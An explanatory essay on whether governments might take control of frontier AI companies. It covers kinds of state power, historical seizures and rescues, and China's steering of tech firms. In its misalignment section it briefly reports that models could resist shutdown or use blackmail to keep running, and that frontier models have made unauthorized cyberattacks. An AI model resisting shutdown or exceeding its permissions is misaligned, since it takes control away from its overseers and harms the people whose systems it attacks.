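# Would governments take control of private AI companies?

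## What it would mean for a government to control an AI company

A small number of private firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These frontier AI companies sell access to systems that write software, find security flaws and work through long tasks with little supervision. Researchers and officials have argued for several years about whether governments will leave such firms in private hands. The debate gained real cases in 2026, when the US government blacklisted one company, forced a model offline for a time and talked about owning shares. Formal rules were still limited at the end of that year. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported in December that six chief executives had signed an accord with President Trump in September, but that it was voluntary and relied on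 auditors, and that it remained unclear how much oversight the companies would accept.

Part of the dispute is over what counts as nationalization. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, includes equity stakes, subsidies, government purchasing and export controls, and concludes that nationalization has already begun. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* considers much the same events but finds the United States "not close to formal nationalization". Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) uses "nationalize" to describe federal ownership stakes. The three largely agree on what Washington did, so it helps to start by describing an AI company and what a state can do to it.

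### What there is to control

A frontier company's model weights are its most valuable asset and also the easiest to copy. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals from June 2026, describes weights as a target for state-backed attackers and asks developers to guard against insiders as well as outsiders.

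Computers are harder to move, and a company may depend on other firms for them. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, that the company has commitments of roughly $800 billion for computing and about $131 billion on hand. A state can therefore reach a company through its suppliers. In June 2026, according to public reporting that The Cairo Review cites, Amazon's cloud division alerted US officials to a possible way of misusing Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

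Staff can resign, and their work matters because a frontier model loses most of its value within months, when a newer one appears. Customers bring in the revenue, and they notice what governments think. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports a warning to investors that official attitudes to Anthropic could damage its relationships with commercial customers and partners.

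A government that bought ordinary shares in Anthropic would gain a financial interest but very little control. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect a board, and the board appoints a chief executive. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic's founders will instead largely run the company through a special Class F share for as long as enough of them stay. Once enough founders have left, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, takes over. Until then, founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

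### Four powers, and ownership

A government may have four powers over an AI company. The power to see lets it find out what the company is doing, through reports, tests or inspectors. The power to stop lets it forbid something, such as a release, a sale or a training run. The power to direct lets it make the company do work that the company would otherwise have done later or not at all. The power to run the company lets it pick the managers and make the day-to-day decisions.

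Tarnwell is an invented company with one leading model, 2,000 employees, rented data centres and a million paying customers. Its founders and a few investment funds own its shares, and they keep them in the next four cases.

Suppose first that Tarnwell must send a regulator its safety-test results before every release. Even if the results show that a new model gives useful help with nerve agents, Tarnwell can legally release it. California's SB 53 comes close to this arrangement. The law applies to foreseeable harm on the scale of 50 deaths or more than a billion dollars in damage, but an article in Just Security points out that companies only have to report on their mitigations and do not have to halt deployment.

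Without the reporting law, a trade minister who could forbid any sale might ban Tarnwell's model overnight because a rival firm told her it was dangerous. She would have no test results, and she could not make Tarnwell repair the model or build a different one. Something similar happened in June 2026, when the US Department of Commerce placed export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export controls require a licence before listed technology reaches foreign countries or foreign nationals, so Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers to be sure of complying. The department later lifted the restrictions. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) concluded that Washington was now able and willing to stop a model but had not settled who should decide or on what evidence. The policy researcher Helen Toner suggested to Axios that officials should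 instead assess the strongest models inside each company at regular intervals, perhaps quarterly, which would in effect give the government more power to see what companies have built.

In another version, the army has a legal claim on a fifth of Tarnwell's computing, ahead of any customer. Tarnwell must do the army's work, but the army learns nothing about the company's other projects and has no say over what the public can buy. The closest American tool is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president prioritise and direct some private production for national defence. In 2023 the Biden administration put the law to a milder use, making developers share safety-test results and information about large computing clusters.

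Running a company is the hardest of these powers to separate from the others, because a manager can normally see, halt and redirect whatever she manages. The state can still have this power without the others if the law makes the manager independent enough of the ministries. For example, if Tarnwell ran out of money, the state could appoint an administrator required by law to serve the creditors. She would hire and dismiss staff and sign leases, but ministers would receive no reports from her, hold no veto and get no computing time. The founders would still own their shares, though these might be worth little.

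The percentage of a company that a state owns is a poor guide to what it can decide. A state can own shares without having any of these powers. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5 percent stake, and Kalash wants any such holding to sit in a separate public fund with its votes capped or suspended. If a fund of that kind bought 5 percent of Tarnwell, the public would share in the profits and Tarnwell's managers would carry on as before. A golden share, by contrast, may be worth almost nothing but carries a veto over certain decisions. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* mentions calls for governments to hold such vetoes where an AI company threatens public safety.

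Here, a government controls an AI company when it makes decisions the company would otherwise make, whether or not it owns a stake. By this definition, the passive 5 percent stake gives a government no control, and a reporting duty gives it very little. The June export restrictions did give the government control for as long as they lasted.

### The ladder from reporting to ownership

The Cairo Review ranks these arrangements in stages, by how much control they take from the company. The lowest stage is visibility, which means mandatory reporting, tests of models, and disclosure of computing clusters and incidents. The second is conditional permission, under which the government has a say in certain releases, limits who may use the riskiest capabilities, or restricts the release of weights. The third, operational integration, brings secret development work for the state, priority use of computers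 and electricity, and dependence on defence contracts. What the article calls hard nationalization follows these three.

A government can own a minority stake in a company, a majority stake, as the US government did with General Motors in 2009, or the whole company, as it did with the railway company Conrail in 1976.

Nationalization, strictly, is the transfer of a company's ownership to the state. In soft nationalization, the government gradually gains control through rules, contracts and pressure while the company stays private. The second term comes from *Soft Nationalization*, a 2024 post from the research group Convergence Analysis. One of the post's writers said in a discussion under it that owning frontier AI is not the same as controlling it. The post lists the measures available to the US government and predicts that it would combine the milder ones and turn to full ownership only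 as a last resort.

The Cairo Review uses its ranking of stages as a forecast too, and expects hard nationalization to become a serious option only after the earlier stages have failed or a crisis has struck. The events of June 2026 fit that order badly. Federal testing before release was still voluntary, under an executive order that offered companies a 30-day route for giving the government early access and rejected any licensing of models. Yet the Commerce Department was already able to take two models off the market, and *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that both Trump and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders were open to partial public ownership. Washington was trying measures from the middle of the ranking and discussing those at the top before it had finished those at the bottom. The ranking is therefore more reliable for judging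 how intrusive a measure is than for predicting which measure comes next.

### Three reasons to expect a takeover, and a reply

People who expect governments to go further usually start from one of three harms. They argue that the harm would alarm officials or voters, and that this alarm would lead governments to act.

Misalignment is when an AI system pursues goals or takes actions its developers did not intend. In this argument, a misaligned system does damage, for example by breaking into computers it had no permission to enter. Officials conclude that the company cannot control its product, and the government takes over decisions about testing and release, or even custody of the weights. Anthropic's own prospectus, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, says that models could "resist shutdown" and resort to blackmail to stay in operation. A prospectus lists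 risks whether or not they are likely, but AP reports that frontier models have already carried out unauthorized cyberattacks.

Concentration of power means that a few people or organisations become able to decide important matters without effective checks. If armies, banks and hospitals come to depend on a handful of models, the executives who supply them can set terms or refuse certain uses. The government may then act to take those decisions back because officials resent a private veto over public business. The Cairo Review expects the state's position to harden once a model becomes strategically indispensable. The government may also act because the public objects to rule by unelected businessmen. Ackerman (2026) makes this complaint in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, which calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs.

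The argument that job losses could lead to government control depends more on elections than on security agencies. If AI systems do people's work for less money, unemployment could rise or wages fall, voters could blame the companies, and politicians could respond with special taxes, a public share of the profits or outright ownership. The government may well want only the companies' money, not control over what they do. *Soft Nationalization* includes mass unemployment among its concerns, but treats economic stability as a weaker motive than national security for the measures it lists. AI has at least become an election issue. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an exit poll from that month's congressional elections in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. That figure does not separate worry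 about jobs from other concerns, such as data centres.

The reply to all three is that states already hold final authority, meaning they can decide the outcome when they disagree with a company. A frontier company's offices, staff and data centres sit on some government's territory, under its courts and police. Anthropic disabled two models for every customer after a single decision by one department. If the reply is right, a takeover would give the state no authority it lacks and would mostly add the burden of management. But people who forecast a takeover can agree that states hold final authority and argue that this lets a state take over whenever its officials decide that lesser measures have failed.

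### Could, would and should

Arguments about state control often confuse whether a state could take over an AI company with whether it would. Whether it could depends on law, money and skill. The Cairo Review notes that a direct takeover in the United States would raise problems of compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law that nobody could resolve quickly. Whether it would depends on what those in office want and how much of it they already get through easier measures, so the answer can change with an election. Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, while AP expects the Democrats, who take over Congress in 2027, to have a new chance to legislate.

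A good argument about whether a government should take control of an AI company can be a poor forecast of whether it will. R Street's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* objects that nationalizing AI would breed cronyism, with companies working to please politicians to keep their protection and contracts. That is a reason against nationalization, but it gives little reason to expect politicians to refrain, since some of them would welcome that treatment. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue that Congress should turn the two companies into public agencies if they fail financially. (This is the data scientist Nathan Sanders, not the senator.) Their proposal applies to companies too weak to survive, unlike the argument from concentrated power, which is about companies that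 have grown too strong.

Influential people's opinions about what should happen affect what will happen. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, and officials will find it easier to take a power that a company subject to it has requested. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes a fuller proposal that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on November 30, 2026. It combines authority to block unsafe models with independent evaluators working inside the companies. Congressman Greg Casar responded that slowing down was insufficient and that he and Senator Sanders had a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Both proposals would expand the government's power to stop dangerous AI, and Amodei's would also let outsiders see more of what the companies do,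 but both would leave the companies in private hands.

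## How states dealt with powerful private companies before AI

The British and American governments have taken charge of private businesses several times. Six episodes, spread over more than two centuries, provide a first test of the idea that governments are more likely to take over a company if it is powerful.

### The East India Company

In 1765 the East India Company, a London trading company owned by its shareholders, obtained from the Mogul emperor the right to collect the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. It already had an army. Its shareholders expected riches, and they pushed the annual dividend from 6 percent to 12.5 percent by 1767, according to *The Government of India* by the lawyer Courtenay Ilbert. Parliament wanted a share as well. That year it capped the dividend and let the company keep its territories in return for £400,000 a year.

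The East India Company's profits were largely imaginary. Its employees were getting rich on private trade and bribes while the company ran up debts of more than £6 million. A famine in 1770 killed more than a third of Bengal's people. In July 1772 the directors admitted that the company was £1,293,000 short of what it had to pay over the next three months. Lord North's government lent it £1.4 million in 1773, on condition that it send its accounts to the Treasury every six months and pay no dividend above 6 percent until it had repaid the loan.

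The Regulating Act of 1773 named a governor-general and four councillors to govern Bengal and required the East India Company's directors to give the government copies of their correspondence from India. Parliament explained in the preamble that the company's charter powers had failed to prevent abuses, which had damaged public credit.

The arrangement worked badly. Three of the new councillors regularly outvoted the governor-general, Warren Hastings. The East India Company's shareholders kept him in office after the House of Commons called for his recall. In 1783 Charles James Fox proposed handing the company to seven commissioners, who would also have controlled every appointment in India. His opponents called this a grab for patronage, and the king had the bill defeated in the House of Lords.

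William Pitt's India Act of 1784 gave British ministers the final say over how the East India Company governed. A Board of Control, which included two senior ministers, could read all the company's papers, rewrite its dispatches to India, and send its own orders if the directors delayed. The company kept its shareholders and its trade, and its directors still made most appointments. The arrangement was an early form of what is now called soft nationalization.

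Parliament took another 74 years to end the East India Company's rule in India. In 1813 it opened most of the India trade to other merchants, and in 1833 it made the company close its commercial business and govern India in trust for the Crown. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the Government of India Act of 1858 transferred the company's powers, property and armed forces to the Crown, 85 years after the Regulating Act.

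An 1833 law promised the East India Company's shareholders 10.5 percent a year out of Indian revenues, and Parliament could end the payments only by giving them £200 for every £100 of stock. The company survived as a shell until 1874. Its soldiers were harder to transfer than its property because many of the European troops denied that Parliament could move them into the Crown's service, and demanded a bounty. The government offered to discharge them.

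Ilbert concluded from this history that when a chartered company governs territory on a large scale, the government soon has to accept financial responsibility for the company and control it directly. His conclusion is about companies that tax people and fight wars, so it applies to AI companies only if they come to do something comparable.

### Railways and telephones in the First World War

American railways were in trouble before the United States entered the First World War in April 1917. The National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads* (2021) reports that their problems were critical by 1916, after Congress and the Wilson administration had tried for years to address the industry's economic struggles. War traffic and a severe winter then nearly halted service, according to the encyclopedia entry *Railroad Control Act 40 Stat. 451 (1918)*.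 President Wilson proclaimed federal control on December 26, 1917, and it began two days later.

Wilson took control of the railways under an Act of Congress of August 1916 (U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, 1927). The Federal Control Act (U.S. Congress, 1918) then capped the owners' annual compensation at their average operating income over the three years to June 1917, and the government kept anything the railways earned above that. The Northern Pacific's compensation was $30,130,068.81 a year, according to Judge Williams in a later lawsuit.

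William McAdoo, the Treasury secretary, became director general of the railways. He filled the senior posts with experienced railway managers and, according to Financial History (2024), told them to set aside their loyalty to their own companies. The government also ordered more than 100,000 railway cars and 1,930 engines. Yet the railways remained privately owned, as EBSCO's *The Railway Control Act* notes. In the *Transportation Act of 1920*, Congress defined federal control as "possession, use, control, and operation", without mentioning ownership.

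In the 1918 law, the government promised to return the railways within 21 months of a peace treaty, and *U.S. government takes over control of nation's railroads* records that they were private again in March 1920. Arguments about money went on for longer. Weeks after getting its lines back, the Western Pacific claimed $14.3 million for lost income and damage, according to *USRA and Utah Railroads*.

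The US government controlled telephone networks for a shorter time. Congress authorised this in July 1918, and at the start of August the Post Office took over the networks of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) and smaller firms. It kept the companies' managers in place, compensated the owners and returned the networks after a year.

### Nuclear technology

The US army built the atomic bomb with public money, so the government did not have to take it from a private company. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress gave a civilian Atomic Energy Commission ownership of fissionable material and almost all the plants that made it. Congress also restricted atomic information and barred private patents on atomic weapons. Private firms still did much of the work under contract. General Electric, for example, ran the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State.

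By 1954 Congress wanted a civilian nuclear industry. A new Atomic Energy Act let companies build and own reactors under licence. The government kept the weapons and continued to own the reactor fuel for another ten years.

Kim gives a related example from electricity. During the First World War, the Wilson administration began building a dam and factories at Muscle Shoals, on the Tennessee River, to make a substitute for the Chilean saltpetre used in explosives. Henry Ford bid for them in 1921 and promised a million jobs. Congress rejected his bid and later set up the public Tennessee Valley Authority. Kim connects this to AI by pointing to the publicly funded research and tax incentives behind the technology. Even so, the companies own the models, so a government that wanted a monopoly like the one Congress created in 1946 would first have to take property from them.

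### Truman and the steel mills

In late 1951 American steelmakers and their union failed to agree on new contracts. US troops were fighting in Korea, and President Harry Truman feared that a strike would cut off the supply of weapons. On April 8, 1952, a few hours before the strike was to begin, he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to run the mills for the United States, and Truman's order let the companies keep paying dividends. They obeyed under protest and sued.

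The Supreme Court ruled six to three against Truman's seizure of the steel mills on June 2. Writing for the Court in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, Black (1952) reasoned that a president's power to seize property must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No act authorised this seizure, and Black held that the president's role as commander in chief did not let him take private property to keep a labour dispute from stopping production. That was a matter for Congress, which in 1947 had rejected a proposal to allow such seizures in emergencies. The Defense Production Act did contain seizure provisions at the time, but the government had found them "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming", and Congress later let them lapse.

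Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result and wrote an opinion of his own, which has become better known than Black's. The Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion* calls it the gold standard for analysing executive power. The centre exists to promote Jackson's legacy, but courts do rely on his scheme, which sorts a president's actions by what Congress has done about the matter:

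1. Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication. The president then has his own powers plus all that Congress can delegate, and anyone who challenges him carries a heavy burden.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the outcome is likely to depend more on events than on legal theory, and in which a passive Congress may invite a president to act.
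3. The president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. His power is then at its lowest, and he can win only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Jackson placed the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had already provided other methods, none of which Truman had used. The government could seize a plant that failed to fill compulsory orders, condemn property and pay for it, or use the procedures of the Taft-Hartley Act, a labour law, to delay a strike.

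The ruling therefore bars a president from seizing a company on his own authority when Congress has set out other ways to handle the problem. Congress can still authorise a seizure. The law is less settled for emergencies that Congress has not provided for. Fisher notes in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube CO. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)* that only Black and Justice William Douglas insisted on specific authority for a seizure. Justice Tom Clark thought a president had extensive powers in a grave emergency if Congress had set no procedure, and Justice Harold Burton left open what a president could do if an attack were imminent.

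A president who wanted to seize an AI company after a serious cyberattack could try to do so without a statute, but would be on safer legal ground with one. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), which struck down President Truman's seizure of steel mills, Justice Jackson wrote that presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action. Officials who use export controls can claim this strong position because the controls rest on statutes, though a court could still find that they had gone further than the statute allows.

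In 1952, the US government held the country's steel mills for 55 days before the Supreme Court ruled against the seizure. The owners then got the mills back, and the union went on strike. If the government held an AI company for that long, it could copy the model weights, and a judge could not reliably undo that.

The government has since found an easier way to keep a steel plant running, through an agreement that gave it something close to the control Truman had tried to take by order. The Trump administration obtained a golden share in U.S. Steel when it approved the company's sale to Nippon Steel of Japan. The R Street Institute reports that it used this stake to stop the closure of an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

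### AT&T

AT&T dominated American telephone service for most of the twentieth century, and the government challenged its power three times. In 1913, under threat of an antitrust suit, the company agreed to sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, connect independent telephone companies to its long-distance lines and stop buying competitors without approval. The Justice Department sued in 1949 to separate AT&T from its manufacturing arm, Western Electric. A 1956 settlement let AT&T keep Western Electric but confined it largely to regulated communications and made it license its existing patents. The department sued again in 1974, and under the resulting settlement AT&T gave up its local telephone companies on January 1, 1984. Shareholders kept their AT&T stock and received stock in seven new regional companies.

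In those 71 years the government took over AT&T's network only once, in 1918, because of the war. For much of the remaining time, regulation both restrained and helped the company. The R Street Institute argues that American communications regulators spent much of the century protecting monopolies from competition. It quotes the economist Alfred Kahn on the constant pressure regulators face to protect the health of the companies they oversee. An AI company that accepted close supervision might get similar protection.

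### AIG and General Motors

The insurer American International Group (AIG) had sold so much protection against losses on mortgage securities that in September 2008 it could not meet demands for cash. The Federal Reserve feared that AIG's failure would spread through the financial system and lent the company $85 billion under an emergency lending power. In return the government took a 79.9 percent stake, and AIG got a new chief executive. The Treasury sold its last shares in December 2012, and the government reported an overall gain of almost $23 billion.

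General Motors was running out of cash by the end of the same year. The Bush and Obama administrations lent it money from the fund that Congress had set up for banks, and Obama's officials forced out its chief executive. GM went through bankruptcy in 2009, and the government received about 61 percent of the new company. The government left everyday management to the company and sold its last shares in December 2013, at a loss of more than $10 billion. GM's old shareholders got practically nothing, while AIG's kept about a fifth of their company.

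| Case | What prompted action | Power used | How long | What owners received | Was control returned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | Near-bankruptcy, misrule, then rebellion | Acts of Parliament | 85 years from oversight to abolition | 10.5% a year, with buyout at £200 per £100 of stock | No |
| Railways and telephones | War | Acts of Congress and proclamations | 26 months; 12 months | Railways: up to average earlier income; telephones: agreed compensation | Yes |
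| Nuclear technology | War and the bomb | Atomic Energy Acts | Near-monopoly for 8 years; weapons permanently | No company to buy out | Private reactors allowed under licence |
| Steel mills | Threatened strike in wartime | President's order, which the Court struck down | 55 days | Dividends could continue | Yes |
| AT&T | Market power | Antitrust suits and settlements | At intervals, 1913 to 1984 | Stock in the new companies | Company stayed private |
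| AIG and General Motors | Financial collapse | Emergency loans and share stakes | Four to five years | AIG: about a fifth; GM: almost nothing | Yes, through share sales |

### How often a company's power was the reason

AT&T is the only case in which the government clearly acted because a company was powerful. It restricted AT&T and later broke it up. War prompted action on railways, telephones, nuclear technology and steel mills, and financial collapse prompted the rescues of 2008 and 2009. The East India Company partly fits all three patterns. Members of Parliament objected to its power and conduct, but Parliament first gained firm authority over the company when it needed a loan, and ended its rule after a rebellion.

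Most of these cases suggest that a government takes control in a crisis when the country badly needs the company. The government stepped in at AIG because it feared what a collapse would do to everyone else, and Truman seized the steel mills because the army needed steel. This is hard to reconcile with the view that concentrated power leads to a takeover, though the East India Company fits fairly well if power gives the government a motive and it waits for a crisis to act. On this evidence, an AI company would be most exposed if the country depended on it and it then ran out of money, or if a war began. The first possibility is worth taking seriously because Anthropic's computing commitments are several times its cash.

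Governments gave back the railways, the telephones and the steel mills, and they sold their shares in AIG and General Motors. They kept control of nuclear weapons and of India, which Britain had taken over from the East India Company. Both cases centrally involved armed force, which states usually think only they should control. Two cases are weak evidence for a rule, but they suggest that lasting government control of AI is more likely if officials see the models as weapons than if they only think the companies have too much of the market.

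None of the six episodes began with voters blaming a company for replacing workers. The General Motors rescue comes closest because one of its aims was to save jobs, but the government was trying to keep a large employer in business.

### The companies that stayed private

These six cases are on the list because a government did something, so they cannot show how likely a takeover is. Suppose 40 companies in the past two centuries were as powerful in their day as OpenAI is now, and governments took over four of them. The rate would be one in ten, but someone who studied only those four would think a takeover was certain. There is no agreed list of such companies, so nobody can work out the real rate.

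The missing companies include Standard Oil, Google, Amazon and Meta. Standard Oil controlled most American oil refining when the Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911, and its shareholders received stock in the successor companies. Google, Amazon and Meta grew into some of the world's largest companies over about two decades. American and European authorities fined them, sued them and wrote new rules for them, but took over none of them. With these companies included, a takeover looks like an unusual response to private power.

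Other omitted cases ended in takeovers. Mexico expropriated foreign oil companies in 1938 and Iran did so in 1951, both in peacetime and partly out of resentment at the companies' power. Britain's Labour government nationalised coal, railways and steel after 1945 because public ownership was in its programme. A fuller list would therefore include more takeovers as well as more companies left alone, and politics would explain more of the takeovers. Also, five of the six cases here are American, and in the United States a company can sue the government and win, as the steelmakers did. Companies in many other countries have no such protection.

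## China since 2020: directing technology companies without owning them

Since 2020 the Chinese government has made its largest technology companies follow its direction while leaving nearly all of them in private hands. When the market regulator fined the online shopping company Alibaba a record sum in April 2021, Alibaba said it accepted the penalty "with sincerity". American steelmakers, by contrast, sued over President Truman's seizure of their mills and won. The Chinese government now uses many of the same methods on AI companies.

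### Ant, Alibaba and Didi

Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, ran the payment service Alipay and arranged loans for its users. It planned to list in Shanghai and Hong Kong on November 5, 2020, in a share sale worth $37 billion. McGregor (2020), in *China’s markets welcome homegrown tech*, put Ant's expected value at about $310 billion, more than any of China's four big state banks.

On October 24 Ant's founder, Jack Ma, told a conference in Shanghai that financial regulation was stifling innovation. Regulators summoned him and Ant's top executives on November 2, and the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the company's listing the next day. The official reason, given in the exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020), was that a change in the regulatory environment for financial technology might mean Ant no longer qualified to list.

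Ant then had to reorganise. It sold half of its lending business to state companies and kept only 35 percent of its credit-scoring business, according to a contributor to DigiChina (2023), a Stanford forum on Chinese technology policy. Ma gave up control of the company in January 2023 (Chen, 2023, *Chinese billionaire Jack Ma cedes control of fintech giant Ant Group*). That July, financial regulators fined Ant 7.12 billion yuan ($984 million). The forced sales were the closest the campaign came to nationalization, because state owners acquired parts of a private business.

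The market regulator opened its case against Alibaba in December 2020 and fined it 18.228 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) on April 10, 2021, for tying merchants to its platforms through exclusive arrangements. The fine was 4 percent of the company's 2019 revenue in China. Alibaba also had to send the regulator compliance reports for three years, according to its stock-exchange filing, *Administrative Penalty Decision of Anti-Monopoly Investigation*.

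The ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York on June 30, 2021, although officials had urged it to wait. Two days later the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, opened a security review and stopped Didi from registering new users. App stores soon removed its app. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022, and on July 21 the regulator fined it 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion), plus 1 million yuan each for its chief executive and president. The decision covered 16 violations, including excessive collection of 107 million pieces of facial-recognition data, according to the translation in *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe 'Despicable' Data Abuses* (Webster, 2022). An official also accused Didi of "feigning compliance" and withheld some findings for national security reasons.

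### Power or risk

Chinese officials told the Wall Street Journal that the country's leader, Xi Jinping, personally stopped Ant's share sale (Malay Mail, 2020). The newspaper reported that Xi had come to see the influence of big private businesses as a challenge to Communist Party rule, according to finews.asia's *China's Xi Behind Ant's Failed IPO*. It later reported a different motive. Euromoney's *Spinning Ant’s IPO* describes this later report, in which investigators found that politically connected investors, including a grandson of the former president Jiang Zemin, stood to profit from the sale. Both motives are political, and accounts from unnamed officials cannot settle which mattered more.

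Rogier Creemers, a scholar at Leiden University, thinks this kind of explanation leaves out most of what happened. In *The Great Rectification*, he identifies six aims behind the campaign: managing economic risk, controlling content, answering social concerns, correcting market imbalances, limiting foreign risks and supporting technological development. In The China Story's *The Dreary and the Dramatic*, he points out that officials began drafting the data-protection law in 2018, and in 2019 the cabinet published a list of problems with internet platforms and told ministries to deal with them. Financial regulators also had good reason to worry, because the collapse of China's peer-to-peer lending industry had cost investors, many of them ordinary people, about 800 billion yuan. The central bank drafted new rules for companies like Ant in September 2020, before Ma gave his speech.

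Creemers also asks why Tencent and Didi suffered if Ma was the target. That is a good argument against a personal feud, but Tencent and Didi were powerful too, so Beijing could still have been worried about large companies in general. Private tutoring is a better counterexample to that explanation, because none of the tutoring companies had anything like Ant's influence, yet the government made them give up their main business and become non-profits.

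A competitor had complained about Alibaba's exclusive arrangements since 2015, but regulators took no serious action for five years, so risk alone does not explain why they acted when they did. *Agility Over Stability* (Zhang, 2022) attributes such swings between inaction and enforcement to a system in which a few leaders hold most of the power and often lack good information. Regulators wait for a signal from those leaders and then act together.

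Financial and data risks probably shaped the new rules, while the companies' independence probably helped determine when officials acted and how hard. Officials acted most abruptly against Ant and Didi, which had both openly challenged them. Ma had attacked his regulators in public, and Didi had listed despite a warning. Alibaba's market power led to a large fine, but the regulator justified it in a detailed published decision.

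### How officials steer a private company

One method is the special management share, China's version of the golden share. A state fund buys a stake of about 1 percent, usually in the subsidiary that holds the company's Chinese licences, and gets special rights with it.

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, is the best-documented case. In April 2021 three state bodies, one of them a fund controlled by the Cyberspace Administration, registered a 1 percent stake in a Beijing subsidiary that holds licences for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok (Yang and Goh, 2021). The deal let the state investors name one of the subsidiary's three directors, according to BusinessLIVE's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board* (2021). They chose Wu Shugang, who had supervised online commentary at the Cyberspace Administration. GW Law, the law school of George Washington University, notes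 that his position entitles him to chair a committee on content safety.

A director with one vote in three can be outvoted. But the government's investments in ByteDance and the social network Sina Weibo also gave it a veto over important decisions and a more direct say over content, the law professor Angela Zhang explains in Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*. The regulator's fund bought 1 percent of an Alibaba subsidiary in January 2023 to tighten control over its video service and web browser, according to NZ Herald's sources. These shares are mainly a way to control media. ByteDance also trains AI models, but it said the subsidiary in which the government invested covers only some of its video and information services in China.

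Communist Party branches are more widespread. The party's constitution calls for a branch in any enterprise with three or more full party members, and company law requires the firm to provide the conditions for the branch to operate. A branch in a private company has no formal right to appoint managers, but it gives officials a permanent channel for telling the company what they want and hearing what it is doing.

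AI companies also have to register their models. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion has had to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, regulators treat registration as a condition of launch, so they can stop or shape a product. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, finds that the party's controls on information are built into Chinese models. But the rules do not apply to a model that a company keeps for its own use, so officials would not necessarily learn about a laboratory's most capable system through registration.

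Security reviews let officials delay deals as well as products. Since February 2022, a platform company with data on more than a million users has needed a review before it can list abroad. If that rule had existed a year earlier, Didi could not lawfully have treated the regulator's objections to its listing as advice and gone ahead.

The government can also offer things that AI companies need. It builds computing centres, buys AI services and presses state-owned companies to do the same, and the current five-year plan includes public purchasing and leasing of computing power. Companies must align with state priorities to get this support, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi’s ‘New National System’*. A company whose executive declines a request may lose cheap computing and a large customer, even if the refusal breaks no law.

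### AI companies in 2025 and 2026

The Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in early 2025 surprised China's leaders as well as foreign competitors. The leaders responded by inviting prominent AI developers to high-level party meetings (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). They also tried to keep people and technology in the country. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States.

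That September the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering a chip that the American company Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Both newspapers relied on unnamed sources, so it is uncertain how many companies received instructions or how strict the instructions were. Any effort to end purchases from Nvidia was incomplete. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese technology news, cites a June 2026 report that big Chinese firms were increasingly buying Nvidia's B300 chips directly, despite American export controls.

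Officials have also become stricter about foreign buyers. In January 2026 the commerce ministry announced that it would examine the purchase by Meta, Facebook's parent company, of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders that had moved to Singapore. Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI* (2026), an online newsletter, reports that China's planning agency later treated Manus's product as technology that needed an export licence despite the move, though a newsletter is weak evidence for such an important decision. The Financial Times reported in July that Beijing was consulting companies on how to stop Western acquisitions of advanced technology and leading start-ups, according to the reading list in Hoover Institution's *AI's Wider Availability Is Good for China*.

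Xi warned officials in January 2026 that AI must not "spiral out of control", according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026). By July, Reuters was reporting that Beijing might put export controls on Chinese models, a month after Washington had imposed them on Anthropic's. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) links the possible controls to official concern about models' hacking abilities. Such controls would be hard to reconcile with China's support for open models, because a government cannot recall weights that people abroad have already downloaded.

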